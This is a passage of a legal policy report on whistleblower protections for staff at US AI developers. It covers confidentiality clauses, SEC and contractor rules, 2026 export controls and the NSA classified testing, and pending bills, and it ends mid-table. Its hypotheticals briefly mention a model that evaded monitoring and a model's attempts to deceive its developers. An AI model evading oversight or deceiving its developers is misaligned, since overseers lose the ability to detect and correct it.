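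The trade-secret notice is the nearest equivalent to the anti-gag statement, because the law requires the agreement to mention the employee's rights. But the penalty for omitting it is mild. If a company wins $1 million from an engineer for wilfully misappropriating a trade secret, a court could add up to $2 million in exemplary damages, plus legal fees, provided the contract included the notice. Without the notice, the company would still collect the $1 million, and according to the National Law Review's *NDA Alert*, it might recover the additional sums under state law. The U.S. Code also lets the company substitute a policy document, which employees may never open.

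Rule 21F-17 is stricter. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, titled *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits "any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for information from a lawyer's work for a client.

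The SEC has treated merely imposing a silencing term as a violation. In one case, an employer would give separation pay only to staff who attested that they had filed no complaint against it with any federal agency. The SEC's position was that this requirement broke the rule, according to Mondaq's *Has the SEC Put the Proverbial Horse Before the Cart*. Cooley PubCo's *What does it mean to impede a whistleblower’s ability to communicate* describes a case in which the SEC applied the rule to an officer of a privately held company who restricted a concerned employee's access to its computer systems. Privately held AI developers therefore cannot assume that they are exempt. But both cases settled, so neither tested the SEC's reading in court.

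By November 2024, the SEC had brought 32 enforcement actions over attempts to impede reports, with penalties of up to $18 million, according to GAO. Eleven of those actions came in fiscal 2024, the most in any year. The SEC can fine a company but cannot reinstate a dismissed employee. The rule would help the engineer only if the danger were also a securities matter, for example if the company had told investors that a model passed a safety test it had failed.

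### Whether the contractor rule binds AI companies

An AI company that sells to a federal agency under an ordinary procurement contract is very probably bound by the FAR clause already. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017) implements the funding ban that is now section 742. In the final rule, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Contractor Employee Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017), the agencies rejected two requests that would have exempted much of the AI industry. One would have limited the rule to staff working directly on the government contract. The other would have excluded commercial products, such as an off-the-shelf chatbot subscription.

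The clause has survived the government's recent overhaul of its procurement rules. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* reports that the overhaul deleted only one obsolete clause from the relevant part. The Defense Department uses the same text, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Solicitation provision and contract clause* (2022). Bidders must also declare that they will not impose such confidentiality agreements, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting with Entities that Require Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements* (2017).

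Companies must pass the clause on to their subcontractors, so an AI developer whose model reaches an agency through a cloud provider may be bound without having a federal contract of its own. But the procurement rules do not govern every federal deal. The Defense Department, for example, often buys prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which do not automatically include the clause. Without seeing a company's agreements, outsiders cannot be sure that it is bound.

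Even where it applies, the clause covers little of what worries the engineer. A false claim to an agency about a model's test results could count as contract-related fraud, but the danger of an unreleased commercial model would not. The clause also does not cover reports to Congress. Enforcement depends on the government finding a breach, and the agencies admitted in the final rule that they had no insight into when contractors impose such agreements.

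The separate ban on reprisal by federal contractors is broader because it also protects reports of danger and reports to Congress. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, no employment agreement can waive this protection. But the ban does not require a company to mention the protection in the agreement, so staff may not know they have it.

### A model clause

The example text below is meant for every confidentiality, employment and exit agreement that an AI company asks someone to sign. It is not legal advice.

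> **Your right to report a concern**
>
> 1. You may report a concern to Congress, a federal inspector general, or a federal or state regulator, attorney general or law enforcement agency. You do not need to ask or tell the company. You may also report to the company's compliance staff or board, and consult your own lawyer.
> 2. A concern is anything you reasonably believe to be a violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if it breaks no law.
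> 3. You may include confidential company information that the recipient needs to understand the concern, if you provide it in confidence. You may give classified information only to people the government has authorised to receive it, through an approved channel. You may not give export-controlled technology to a foreign person without a licence or exemption. If you are unsure about a document, you should leave it out, describe the concern in general terms and ask the recipient how to proceed.
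> 4. The company will not dismiss you, sue you, reduce your equity or otherwise penalise you for a report that follows these terms. These terms override any conflicting term in any agreement between you and the company.
> 5. These terms do not permit disclosure to the press or the public. They cannot protect you from penalties under the laws on classified or export-controlled information.

The first part names recipients because an employee would not know who "the appropriate authorities" are. When the agencies wrote the contractor rule, they endorsed a sample sentence that allows reports to "a designated investigative or law enforcement representative", whom few engineers could identify. The list includes the company's own compliance staff because the main federal law protecting people who report to the SEC does not cover those who report only internally, as AIWI points out. Staff need not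 tell the company before reporting, because advance notice gives it time to prepare, as the Federal Trade Commission found.

The list leaves out independent evaluators such as METR. A company could add an evaluator by name and specify what staff may share with it. OpenAI and the researchers it fired in October disagree about whether the researchers' communications broke company rules. A written list would at least have given both sides a text to cite.

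The second part fills the largest gap in the trade-secret immunity, which requires a suspected violation of law. For the same reason, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends protecting reports of dangers to public health and safety. But a company can consent only to the use of its own secrets. If the engineer's logs contain a customer's confidential data, only that customer can permit the disclosure, unless the statutory immunity applies.

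The third part adds the practical instructions that the government's statement lacks, and its last sentence lets people begin a report before they know which rules apply to each document.

The fourth part gives the clause priority because an employee may sign several agreements over the years with conflicting terms. It mentions equity because of the 2024 dispute and because equity makes up so much of the pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. An engineer on that salary would have roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year at stake.

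The clause should appear beside the signature, not in a policy document that the agreement mentions. It must also be in exit agreements, since those caused the trouble at OpenAI. To check this, the company needs a list of all its agreements. The NSA had no such list when its Office of the Inspector General examined its agreements. Because people forget what they signed, Ganz and Koch suggest workplace postings or an annual written notice that staff must acknowledge. According to AIWI, California's frontier AI law already requires an annual notice, but OpenAI doesn't commit to providing one in its policy.

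An omitted clause has no effect, so the penalty for omitting it has to be set outside the agreement. A law could treat every agreement as if it contained the clause and fine the company for each agreement that omits it. The engineer could then still rely on the promise in the fourth part even if the company had left it out. The fine would need to be large, since Ganz and Koch note that annual revenue in the AI industry often exceeds $5 billion, and the SEC's record penalty of $18 million is less than 0.4% of that.

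Even without a new law, a company could promise all its staff in writing that the clause applies to every agreement they have signed. Contractors already do something similar when they notify staff that old restrictions no longer apply. Regulators can also check some agreements in advance. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which investigates retaliation under more than 20 federal laws, will not close a case whose settlement restricts future reports to the government.

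### False comfort and careless disclosure

An engineer who trusts a reassuring notice might report a danger, lose their job and then discover that no law prohibits the dismissal. AIWI makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's policy. It found no binding language that would make the promise against retaliation enforceable beyond existing law. It also warned that standard employment terms, which let US technology companies dismiss staff at will, typically preserve management's discretion.

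This objection rules out simply copying the government's statement. It is weaker against the model clause, because an employee can sue over a promise in a signed contract. But the engineer would still have to prove that the report caused the dismissal, perhaps in private arbitration, and could not count on getting the job back. A company could make its promise more credible by agreeing to have disputes heard in court and to pay the legal fees of any employee who wins. It could also pay for an hour with an independent lawyer before a report, since the cost of advice deters people too. Several pending bills would go further by creating rights that no contract could waive.

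AI companies are more likely to worry about careless disclosure. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws that contain whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The risk is real, because someone who explains a training method to the wrong person cannot undo the disclosure. A frightened employee might also send far more than the recipient needs.

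The clause limits this risk by excluding the press and the public and by allowing disclosure of only the information a recipient needs. Inspectors general must protect the information they receive against disclosure outside the government, as the agencies pointed out when contractors raised the same worry in 2017. State offices and congressional staff vary more in how securely they can store a file describing how to defeat a model's safeguards. This is another reason to begin with a general description and arrange a secure transfer later.

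Broad wording could also produce many weak reports, but a volume like the SEC's is unlikely because the SEC pays awards for useful information and this clause offers none. Two people alone sent the SEC more than 14,000 tips in fiscal 2024. An official is more likely to receive a sound warning and fail to understand it. Ganz and Koch want any agency that takes AI reports to have technical experts available, and a general description without the logs would make those experts' job harder.

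## Frontier models under export control and classified testing, 2026

A company can write a clause that lets its staff report its secrets, but it cannot waive government restrictions. In June 2026 the government began to impose such restrictions directly on AI models. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, and President Trump ordered the NSA to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Commerce withdrew its controls after 18 days, but the classified test remains. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had told the government and were keeping their methods secret.

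### The June export letters

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The two share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and a small group of trusted partners used it for cyber defence.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to supply either model to any destination in the world or to any "foreign person", according to the letter as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included foreign staff in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.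 Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides negotiated despite disagreeing about how serious a reported flaw in Fable's safeguards was. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the controls on Fable stayed in place. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that he withdrew the remaining controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day.

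For 14 days, therefore, an Anthropic researcher on a work visa could not lawfully use Mythos without a licence, and for 18 days the same was true of Fable. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. It could also exclude potential whistleblowers, because people who cannot use a model are unlikely to notice it misbehaving.

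### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement on a single company without a public rulemaking. The bureau had sent such letters to chip companies before. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

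Both grounds existed before 2026, but the department had never applied them to an AI model or treated remote use of one as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that letting people abroad use American software over the internet was not an export, as long as they received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that members thought the bureau lacked it. A regulation about military intelligence in named countries is also an odd basis for restricting users in Canada.

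Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible but distinguished between a model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. Some outputs might also count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone develop a cyberattack tool. Access is the hardest to fit because a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology, because the bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release.

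The department's best reply is that someone could extract technology through distillation, by training a rival model on a very large number of the first model's answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, so the possibility of extraction does not seem to be enough to trigger the rule. The department's theory looks weak for ordinary customers and much stronger for foreign employees who work directly with weights or training code. Whistleblowers at AI companies are likely to handle such material, so they can't assume that the weakness of the June letter protects them.

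Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order struck down, according to The Next Web (2026). A week later the department withdrew the controls that Legion was challenging, so the case may end without a ruling on whether the department had the power to impose them.

The department has kept that power. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread, S&P Global (2026) reported. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies.

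Private letters can leave employees unaware that a file on their computer has become controlled. Bloomberg published the June letter after four days, but staff at another company might never see the letter their employer received. The public rules are also confusing. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled the export of some model weights. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but by mid-2026 it had neither removed the text from the Code of Federal Regulations nor enforced it, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). An engineer who looked up the law could still find a restriction that the government had said it was rescinding.

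### The NSA's classified test

On 2 June, ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order required a group of agencies led by the NSA to design a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the NSA's director makes the final decision on which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

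Under the order, a developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may help to choose those partners. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order left the term "covered frontier model" undefined and gave the agencies until 1 August to work out the details. The agencies finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

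The scheme is formally voluntary, but Kessler's testimony suggests what might happen to a company that refused to take part. HSF Kramer notes reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 while officials examined security concerns. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not identify the models or his sources, so his account is hard to check, but it is consistent with the government's conduct in June.

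A secret threshold makes it hard for staff to dispute a decision. Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet it. Suppose a company's safety team believes that the NSA has wrongly cleared a dangerous model. With the company's permission, the team could publish its own unclassified test results, but it could not show that those results should have put the model over the threshold without revealing where the threshold is.

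The order makes early government access subject to confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements. These requirements may be meant mostly to protect companies' secrets while officials hold them. The framework is unpublished, so it is unclear what company staff must sign. A government nondisclosure agreement would have to include either the anti-gag statement or the narrower wording the law allows for outsiders doing intelligence work.

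After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to have technical staff work alongside government evaluators during testing. Those employees would be well placed to notice a flawed test but would also face some of the tightest restrictions on whom they could tell.

### Staff objections to classified military work

In spring 2026 more than 600 Google employees, including staff at Google DeepMind, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. They argued that Google's models might otherwise be used in surveillance or lethal targeting without employees knowing or being able to prevent it, according to AINews' *Google Employees Challenge Pentagon AI Deal Over Classified Oversight*, which draws on The Verge and Reuters. Google had reportedly signed, or was about to sign, an agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement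 restricted domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful government decisions.

OpenAI took the opposite view and accepted classified work with safeguards. It keeps its models on managed cloud infrastructure instead of installing them in military hardware, and its security-cleared engineers and alignment researchers stay involved.

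This partly addresses the Google employees' wish for someone independent to be able to check the safeguards. A cleared OpenAI engineer who saw a prohibited use could, as a contractor's employee, report it to an inspector general. The engineer could not tell uncleared colleagues, and possibly not even the managers responsible for enforcing the contract. An inspector general is independent of the company but works within the government whose conduct is in question. If the use was lawful but the engineer thought it wrong, the inspector general might dismiss the complaint as a policy disagreement.

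### The December cryptography disclosures

On 2 December, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies said the discoveries did not create an immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, the two companies said in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They also said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

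The White House promoted the statement alongside one from the DNI, Jay Clayton, who chairs its task force on superintelligence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordination as an attempt to calm the public after a week of confusing warnings. VandeHei reports that the private talks began in the summer and that the administration asked the companies to pause this line of work. It is unclear whether all of them did.

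Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production. The December weaknesses were in cryptography already in use, so publishing the methods could have helped attackers before users had time to switch. Withholding the methods was reasonable, and telling the government first gave officials time to prepare a warning.

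But this channel worked because the companies' managers chose to use it. If they had kept the discovery to themselves and an engineer had wanted to warn the NSA, the trade-secret immunity would probably not have applied, because finding a weakness in someone else's cryptography breaks no law. The engineer might have had less legal protection for reporting a threat to the whole internet than for reporting a fraudulent invoice. An engineer who thought the public deserved an earlier warning would have had even less protection.

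Neither company said officials had classified the discoveries. As far as the public record shows, the companies consulted the government and then chose to keep the methods secret.

### How private AI information could become classified

If a company refused to keep such a discovery secret, officials would need a legal basis to compel it. Ordinary classification would rarely provide one, because it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. An NSA benchmark result qualifies even if company staff run the test, but a discovery that a company makes with its own staff and money normally does not.

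Telling the NSA about a discovery probably does not change the status of the company's own records. Officials could classify the NSA's analysis, but the original notes would still belong to the company. "Control" is the least certain part of the test. If a company agreed to let the government decide who saw a set of results, officials might argue that they now controlled the information. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the new framework may face probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety tests. The more of this work they do jointly with the NSA, the harder it will be to tell which results are private.

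Nuclear information is the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design of nuclear weapons are "Restricted Data" from the moment someone creates them, whether or not the government was involved. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, apply the rule to AI models. They think a model that gave instructions for a nuclear weapon would very likely be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had pieced the instructions together from public sources.

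The main precedent is a 1979 case in which the government sued *The Progressive* magazine to stop it from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had used interviews and public material, but a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction because the article combined the ideas in a new way. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to classify what private people work out for themselves.

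Under this rule, evaluators who test whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon might record Restricted Data in an ordinary company log without realizing it, and they could not then show that log to an uncleared lawyer. But the rule does not cover cyberattacks, cryptography or a model's attempts to deceive its developers. The criminal penalties for communicating Restricted Data also apply only to people who intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so, though the judge in the *Progressive* case interpreted this requirement loosely.

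The government can also keep private inventions secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When someone applies for a patent, the Patent and Trademark Office can show the application to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order normally lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it. Someone who knowingly violates an order faces up to two years in prison. An inventor who suffers a loss because of an order can claim compensation.

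A secrecy order can apply to an invention in which the government has no stake, so it can cover more private research than ordinary classification does. But it depends on a patent application, and an AI company that keeps a training method or an attack on encryption as a trade secret never files one. Both December disclosures could have stayed outside this law indefinitely.

### Three documents and five possible recipients

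Suppose an engineer works for an AI company that has a contract with the NSA and has put a model through the classified test. The engineer has three documents:

- An internal memo warns that the model has evaded monitoring. It contains no government information and no details of how the company built the model.
- A technical file describes an unpublished attack on encryption. The Commerce Department's control list includes technology for developing code-breaking tools, so assume that the file needs an export licence.
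- A score sheet gives the model's result on the NSA's benchmark, which officials have classified.

We assume the company has not adopted a clause permitting outside reports. In the table, a "US person" is anyone export law does not treat as foreign.

| Recipient | Safety memo | Technical file | Benchmark result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's lawyer | Yes, in confidence, about a suspected violation of law | The same, if everyone who sees it is a US person | Only if the government clears the lawyer and accepts a need to know |
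| A congressional aide | Probably, in confidence, to report a suspected violation of law | The same, if the aide is a US person | Only cleared staff of an intelligence committee, normally after a complaint to an IG |
| An inspector general | Yes, in confidence, to report a suspected violation of law | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, if the IG is authorised to receive it and the engineer uses a secure method |
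| A foreign colleague | Yes, if company rules allow | No, without a licence or exemption | Almost never |
| A reporter | No; the engineer risks dismissal and a civil suit | No; the engineer also risks an export violation | No; the engineer risks prosecution |

The memo raises the fewest legal problems, but the engineer still has to identify a suspected violation. A court would be unlikely to penalise a confidential talk with a lawyer about whether one had occurred. Without a violation, the safer course is to describe the danger in broad terms to Congress or an inspector general and keep the memo itself at the company. The choice of aide also matters, because the law protecting most federal contractors' employees from reprisal lists members of Congress and representatives of congressional committees but does not expressly mention aides in a member's personal office.

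A US official in the United States can receive the technical file without an export taking place. If the official works at an American agency's office abroad, a licence exception for government use will usually apply. The engineer would still need to check who else might open the file, such as a foreign research fellow in a congressional office. Sending it by ordinary email could also be a mistake if the message passed through a foreign server, although the regulations exempt some transfers with end-to-end encryption.

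Export rules do not cover technology that is already available to the public without restriction, so they exempt Anthropic's July papers but not an unpublished method. The regulation also treats a manuscript as published when someone submits it to editors, including newspaper editors, intending to make it public. It would still be dangerous for an engineer to rely on this provision to give an unpublished method to a reporter. The exemption concerns only export law, the method would still be a trade secret, and officials might not accept that the leak was a publication.

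The engineer's choice of inspector general could matter because a complaint to the Intelligence Community Inspector General goes to Congress through Clayton, who also leads the administration's work on superintelligence. An engineer criticising that work might prefer the Defense Department's inspector general, who would send the complaint to the Secretary of Defense instead.

A complaint that NSA officials had ignored a failed test could be an urgent concern, but one about the company's own plan to release the model probably could not.

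The engineer can use the urgent-concern procedure, the main way to report such findings, because the company has an intelligence contract. Another developer might join the testing framework under a voluntary agreement that doesn't count as a contract for this purpose. Its staff could then hold classified results and take complaints to the ICIG, but without any clear right to have those complaints reach Congress by a deadline.

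Editing a document can also change its category. If the safety team added a sentence to its memo saying that the model had passed the NSA's secret threshold, the engineer could no longer show the memo to an uncleared lawyer until someone authorised removed the sentence.

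## Bills to protect AI whistleblowers and the limits of a lawful disclosure

An engineer who shows each document only to people allowed to see it can still lose their job for doing so, because no general U.S. federal law prevents this. Protection depends on whether the company has a federal contract, whether the danger is also a securities matter, and which state the engineer works in. The main proposal to fill this gap is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House.

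The Act would let AI staff take a retaliation claim to a jury. But it would protect only a "lawful act", and an engineer whose evidence is classified may struggle to meet that condition.

### What staff could report, and to whom

The U.S. Senate text covers two subjects. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

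The first category requires only that a lapse could "potentially" allow a theft. An engineer who reported that too many people could copy a model's weights would not have to show that anyone had tried. But the category does not cover a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, because the trick does not let anyone acquire the model, so a report about it would have to qualify as an AI violation. The danger part of that definition matters most to the engineer with the alarming test logs, because it does not require anyone to have broken a law, and a reasonable belief is enough even if it turns out to be wrong.

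Staff could report to the Attorney General, an "appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with misconduct. Former employees and independent contractors would have the same protection.

The list omits journalists and independent evaluators such as METR. It also doesn't name inspectors general, who would qualify only if they counted as law enforcement or regulators. The NSA is neither, so an engineer who warned it about a weakness in widely used encryption might have no protection under the bill.

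### From a complaint to a jury

If a company dismissed an engineer a week after the engineer briefed a Senate committee, the engineer would have much the same recourse as under Sarbanes-Oxley. The engineer could file a complaint with the Labor Department and, if the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, seek a jury trial in federal court, unless the engineer had caused the delay in bad faith. The burdens of proof would also be the same, and the engineer would first have to show that the briefing contributed to the dismissal.

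An engineer who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees. No contract or company policy can waive these rights, and the company cannot require arbitration first.

The bill's deadlines could mislead employees. It sets time limits for lawsuits of six years from the retaliation and three years from when the employee learned the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten years. But an employee can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department, and the bill takes its rules for those complaints from an aviation whistleblower law that allows just 90 days. An engineer who relied on the six-year limit and waited four months to complain might therefore have no claim. Congress could avoid this by writing a longer limit for complaints into the bill, as it did in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

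### The "lawful act" condition

The bill forbids retaliation "because of any lawful act" of reporting. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same phrase, but the secrets in a securities fraud case usually belong to the company, while some secrets at an AI company may belong to the government.

Suppose the engineer gives a member of Congress a confidential training method as proof that the company lied to a federal agency about a model. The trade-secret immunity of 2016 very probably makes this lawful, since the engineer is telling a federal official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The company's confidentiality agreement cannot remove the protection, because no contract can alter the rights in the bill. The company would be acting illegally if it dismissed the engineer for the disclosure.

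If the danger involves no violation of law, the immunity does not apply. The company could then argue that the engineer misappropriated a trade secret and so did not act lawfully. A court would probably reject this argument, because Congress would have chosen to protect reports of dangers that involve no violation, and few such reports make sense without some company information. But the engineer would be relying on a judge to infer that the bill allows the disclosure. Congress could remove this uncertainty by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

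Now suppose the engineer gives the same office a model's score on the NSA's classified benchmark, and the aide who opens the folder has no clearance. The bill names "any Member of Congress" as a recipient and makes no exception for classified information. But the engineer has broken the rules on access to that information and may have committed a crime under the Espionage Act. On the most natural reading, the disclosure was not lawful, so the company could fire the engineer even if the score proved the warning was right.

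The engineer's lawyer could reply that Congress authorised the disclosure by putting its own members on the list, but this argument would probably fail. When Congress let intelligence staff bring it classified complaints in 1998, it wrote a detailed procedure with security directions. A court is unlikely to find a much wider permission in an employment bill that never mentions classified material.

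The same problem arises with export controls. If a foreign research fellow in the office reads a controlled technical file without a licence, the company can argue that the disclosure was illegal.

The bill also has no rule protecting an engineer who reasonably but wrongly believes that a file contains nothing classified or controlled, although it protects one who reasonably but wrongly believes that the company did something covered by the Act. Mistakes about a file's status are likely when the government can impose controls by sending a private letter to a company's managers.

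An engineer who follows the secrecy rules could still have weaker protection than a colleague who told a senator about an unclassified memo. If the engineer's company has an intelligence contract, the engineer would normally take the benchmark score to an inspector general, whom the bill does not name. The 2018 law against reprisal covers that report but gives no right to sue.

The bill does not mention security clearance decisions. It restricts employers, which it defines as those who pay the worker, so it would not cover an NSA decision to revoke the engineer's clearance. The company could then dismiss the engineer for lacking a clearance, and under *Egan* a court could not review whether the NSA's decision was justified.

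### When the evidence is classified

Even a lawful report can lead to a retaliation claim that is hard to try. Under the aviation law's procedure, the Labor Department must tell the employer about the complaint's allegations and supporting evidence. The engineer would have to keep classified details out of the complaint because the department's investigators and the company's lawyers might not have clearances.

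The government could use the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a civil case if there is a reasonable danger that revealing it would harm national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which requires the head of the responsible department to consider the matter personally and make a formal claim. A company cannot claim the privilege itself, but the government can intervene in a lawsuit between a company and its employee to claim it.

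If the judge accepts the claim, the case may continue without the secret evidence. The engineer might still be able to prove retaliation from the timing of the dismissal, managers' emails and good earlier appraisals, all of which could be unclassified. The engineer would find it harder to show a reasonable belief in a substantial danger if the only proof was the benchmark score. An unclassified letter from an inspector general, stating that the complaint appeared credible, might serve as evidence instead.

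The privilege can also end a case. Courts dismiss a claim if the employee cannot prove it without the secrets, or if the employer needs them for a valid defence. In 2005 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a race discrimination suit by Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, because a trial would have exposed classified information. An AI company could answer the engineer's claim by alleging that the engineer had mishandled classified test data. If the government then withheld the data, the judge might dismiss the case without testing whether the allegation was true.

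A 1980 law lets judges in criminal trials replace some classified evidence with unclassified summaries. No equivalent law covers civil suits, and the bill would not create one.

### The defence-bill amendment

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered protections nearly identical to those in S. 1792 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). If that description is right, the amendment protects disclosures to the same recipients, uses the same danger standard and also doesn't address classified material. Sayidali and colleagues add that it extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

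Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the amendment has a better chance than a separate bill. But submitting an amendment does not add it to the bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 15 June, and on 23 June alone senators submitted more than 100 amendments to it, according to the Congressional Record. These were "ordered to lie on the table", so they have no effect unless senators later take them up.

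### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte, who sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill, later wrote narrower protections with Representative Lori Trahan. These protections appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. The draft keeps the earlier bill's "lawful act" condition, recipients, 180-day period, double back pay and ban on waivers. But it leaves out security vulnerabilities and defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law or related rules.

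The draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law on federal employees, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Obernolte and Trahan probably meant to extend this standard to private-sector employees, because federal employees already have it. But a company could argue that those paragraphs protect only disclosures by government employees and applicants. On either reading, the draft omits dangers to national security that do not also threaten public health or safety.

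The cross-reference also brings in a rule that lets federal employees take classified information to an inspector general, but does not let them give Congress anything an intelligence agency has classified. A benchmark score classified by the NSA would therefore not qualify for disclosure to Congress.

The draft would partly make up for its narrow definition by giving large developers new legal duties, and staff could report breaches of those duties. One duty is to submit to twice-yearly audits by licensed private organisations. The auditors would have access to the developer's staff, but the draft doesn't list auditors as recipients of protected reports, so an engineer who told one the truth about a model might have no clear protection.

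The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Generally applicable laws would remain in force, including section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report violations of any law. The draft's effect on whistleblower rules written for AI developers is less clear.

### California's SB 53

California already has such rules in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority to address the problem. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger might have no protection.

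The danger must also be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model flaw that an engineer believes could kill 20 hospital patients would probably be a substantial and specific danger under Grassley's bill, but it would fall below California's threshold. The engineer could still report a breach of SB 53 itself.

No state can authorise anyone to receive federal secrets. An engineer who gave the benchmark score to an uncleared lawyer in the state Attorney General's office would have the same problem as one who gave it to an uncleared congressional aide.

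| | Outside recipients | What a report may concern | Classified or controlled information | Latest known status |
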